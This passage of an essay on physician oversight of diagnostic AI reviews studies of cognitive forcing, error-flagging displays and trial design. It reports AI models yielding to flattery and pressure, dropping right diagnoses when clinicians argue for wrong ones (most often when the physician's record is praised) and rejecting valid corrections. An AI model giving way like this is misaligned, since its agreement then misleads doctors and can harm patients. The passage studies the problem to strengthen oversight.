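Lopez and colleagues also had the model choose a diagnosis and then argued against its choice. When the model was wrong, they argued for the right diagnosis, and when it was right, they argued for a plausible wrong one. The results make it possible to calculate how much a physician learns when a model changes its mind. If *c* is how often it switches to a right diagnosis and *s* how often it switches to a wrong one, and if the physician and the model were equally likely to be right beforehand, the chance that the physician is right after the model switches is

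$$\frac{c}{c+s}.$$

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis (*c*) | Switched to the wrong diagnosis (*s*) | Chance the physician is right after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

GPT-4o changed its answer almost every time it was challenged, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the physician was right. A switch by GPT-5 with reasoning was much better evidence, but that model also rejected about three-quarters of valid corrections, so a doctor who was right about the asthma patient would usually have failed to change its answer.

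One of Everett's physicians pointed out that the AI had described a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6°F. The AI agreed immediately and thanked the physician. The physician was right, but the results for GPT-4o suggest that a model of that generation might have accepted a false correction just as readily.

Newer models still abandon right answers when a clinician argues for a wrong one. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 questions. When the clinician gave invented but plausible reasons for a wrong answer, about 30% of initially right answers changed to that wrong one. The clinician's stated record also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 1.6% of its right answers when the prompt left out the physician's past performance, and 11.1% when the prompt said the physician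 had been right in all nine previous cases.

The simplest solution is for the software to ask for the physician's diagnosis before showing the AI's, and to keep it from the model. The physician can then compare two independent answers. The experiment with CORA, the agentic system for skin disease, used this method. In real cases, the physician's suspicion can still influence the AI's answer, because a doctor who suspects a panic attack may write a history that emphasises anxiety and leaves out other clues.

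Lopez and colleagues found that when the physician does share a view, adding a statement of doubt such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored most of the accuracy lost to a poor list and kept the benefit of an expert's list. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, but kept only 73.1% of the helpful steps.

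### Making people judge first

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for example by recording their own answer before seeing the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best, finding them frustrating or complex.

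The latest clinical test is less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI suggested one of the two labels without written reasons. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. The other half saw the suggestion first.

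The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's suggestion first. Because there were only two possible labels and the AI was always wrong, every wrong answer matched the AI's, so those who judged first ended up with the AI's label 48% of the time and the others 35% of the time. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance could explain a gap this large in a single block, so the experiment is better evidence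 that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

Participants who judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's claimed accuracy of 96% may have led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. The first of Qazi's cues could mislead in the same way, because a figure from past tests stays the same when the system breaks. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when asked about changes. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions because they can see patterns across many patients.

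An experiment outside medicine found the opposite. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers decided how to handle classroom scenarios. Those who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate and less likely to copy a misleading one. Their advantage was concentrated in the cases where the AI was wrong.

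The difference may be that the trainee teachers committed to a plan and a reason for it, while the heart-sound participants committed only to a label. A doctor who has recorded "verapamil, because of her asthma" has a specific objection ready when the AI recommends adenosine, and may find it harder to give way than one who has recorded only "verapamil". Nobody has tested this directly with physicians. The dermatologists who used CORA also committed to an answer without giving reasons, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

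Another approach is to make people question the AI's plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this on 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that first listed the steps it would take. Before deciding whether to accept the AI's draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, and a third did both.

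The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it did not make the task more demanding. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

Agentic medical systems that show a plan could prompt doctors with the same question about assumptions. This should help with the errors that readers find hardest to see, since a doctor who asks what the recommendation of adenosine assumes may think of the patient's lungs. But an improvement on writing tasks doesn't show that physicians would catch more wrong treatments, or that they would still answer the question carefully after a hundred patients.

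### Displays that point out weak steps and sources

A display could direct physicians to the parts of a long trace that most need checking. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that does this for general reasoning problems. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on.
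2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about each claim. If the sources conflict or there are none, the tool marks the claim as an error.
3. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a program called a solver checks whether it follows from the earlier ones.

The reader then sees the doubtful steps in red, with lines to any later steps that depend on them. For the asthma patient, a misread ECG would be linked to the guideline search that relied on it, so a doctor could see that the whole argument was in doubt.

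On 13 traces, the tool found 80% of the errors that human reviewers had identified, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. At those rates, in a trace with 100 checkable steps and ten errors, it would find eight of the errors and also mark about 18 sound steps. GPT-5, when simply asked to find the errors, caught fewer of them (66%), but more of its marks were correct (43%).

Medicine could produce more false alarms, because guidelines often conflict. The human reviewers also counted mistakes that the model later corrected. By that standard, a tool should mark the agentic model's first choice of adenosine, even though the model later dropped it. ReasonDiag needs the full trace, which many products don't provide.

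Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 users, none of them clinicians, who rated the tool highly for locating errors. The study did not measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers with it. A doctor might also take the lack of a mark as proof that a step is right, but the tool misses one error in five.

Other ideas for the display are only proposals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda and colleagues suggest labelling whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. With that label on a passage about the usual treatment for the asthma patient's heart rhythm, her doctor could see that the passage doesn't settle what is safe for her. They also suggest warning physicians when a search found little useful evidence, and requiring an explicit check before physicians change an answer. Software would have to assign the labels,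 and an incorrect "proves the answer" label could be more persuasive than the citation alone.

A system could also ask the physician to approve each tool call before it runs. This is most promising for calculators, because the doctor would check the inputs before seeing a reassuring score. It would help less with searches, because a doctor could improve a proposed query about adenosine but wouldn't be shown a search on verapamil that the system never proposed. If the system asks for approval a dozen times per patient, many doctors will probably start approving requests without reading them. This approach also still needs a clinical test of whether it reduces acceptance of wrong advice.

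### Reporting results when the AI is wrong

Most evaluations can't show whether a remedy works, because they pool cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that also covers other kinds of AI, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

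The invented figures below show what an average can hide. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A decision is mistaken if the physician rejects right advice or accepts wrong advice.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Mistaken decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 12 | 20 |
| General warning about AI | 64 | 8 | 24 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 14 | 16 |
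| Accurate cue | 72 | 8 | 16 |

The persuasive explanation makes physicians accept more wrong advice, while the accurate cue makes them accept less. A study that reported only the total number of mistaken decisions would not show this difference, because both reduce the total by the same amount. The general warning also reduces acceptance of wrong advice, but it leads physicians to reject so much right advice that they make more mistakes overall.

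A hospital might still prefer the general warning for dangerous drugs, but it can only make that choice if it knows both figures.

### Separating the answer, the trace and the citation

The experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose would vary the answer and the citations. An agentic system also shows a trace, so a full test would have to vary all three. For the asthma patient, the versions could look like this:

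| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Answer | Verapamil (right) or adenosine (wrong) |
| Trace | None, one that leaves out her asthma, or one that mentions it |
| Citation | None, a passage on the usual treatment for her heart rhythm, or a passage that advises against adenosine in asthma |

This gives 18 combinations, including an answer on its own. When the answer is adenosine, the trace that mentions her asthma has to wrongly dismiss it, which gives the doctor a visible mistake to catch. The passage about asthma then contradicts the recommendation, because a genuine source can't prove a wrong answer right.

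Each physician would see each case once, in a randomly chosen version, so that an unusually hard case wouldn't make one version look bad. Physicians would record an answer before seeing the advice and a final answer afterwards. They would then rate their trust and say whether they had noticed an error, so that the ratings couldn't influence the final answer. A control group would answer each case twice without AI.

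The results would distinguish explanations that existing studies do not separate. If a trace that omits the asthma makes physicians more willing to accept both drugs, then reasoning increases acceptance whether or not the answer is right. If a trace that mentions the asthma makes them less willing to accept adenosine but not verapamil, then visible reasoning protects against wrong answers when it contains a sign of the error. If the passage on usual treatment leads physicians to switch from verapamil to adenosine more often than the bare answer does, then citations that merely match the topic cause over-reliance.

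The same design could test a traffic-light cue. Researchers would show some wrong answers with a red light, some with no light, and some with an orange light, which would appear when the rating models share the mistake. If physicians accepted more of the wrong answers with an orange light than with no light, the cue would be doing harm in the cases where it misses the error.

The study would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose half of physicians give up a right answer when the AI is wrong, and researchers want to detect a trace that lowers this to 35%. A common rule of thumb for the number of decisions needed with each version of the trace is

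$$n\approx\frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}=\frac{16\times0.425\times0.575}{0.15^2}\approx174,$$

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. Three versions of the trace would need about 520 decisions in which the physician was first right and the AI wrong. The CORA study had 48.

The study would need about 93 physicians if each answered 16 cases, was right before seeing the advice in 70% of them, and received wrong advice in half of them. But that many errors might make physicians suspicious of all the advice. Wrong advice in a quarter of cases would be closer to how a good system performs. The study would then need about 190 physicians, or more if some were consistently more trusting than others.
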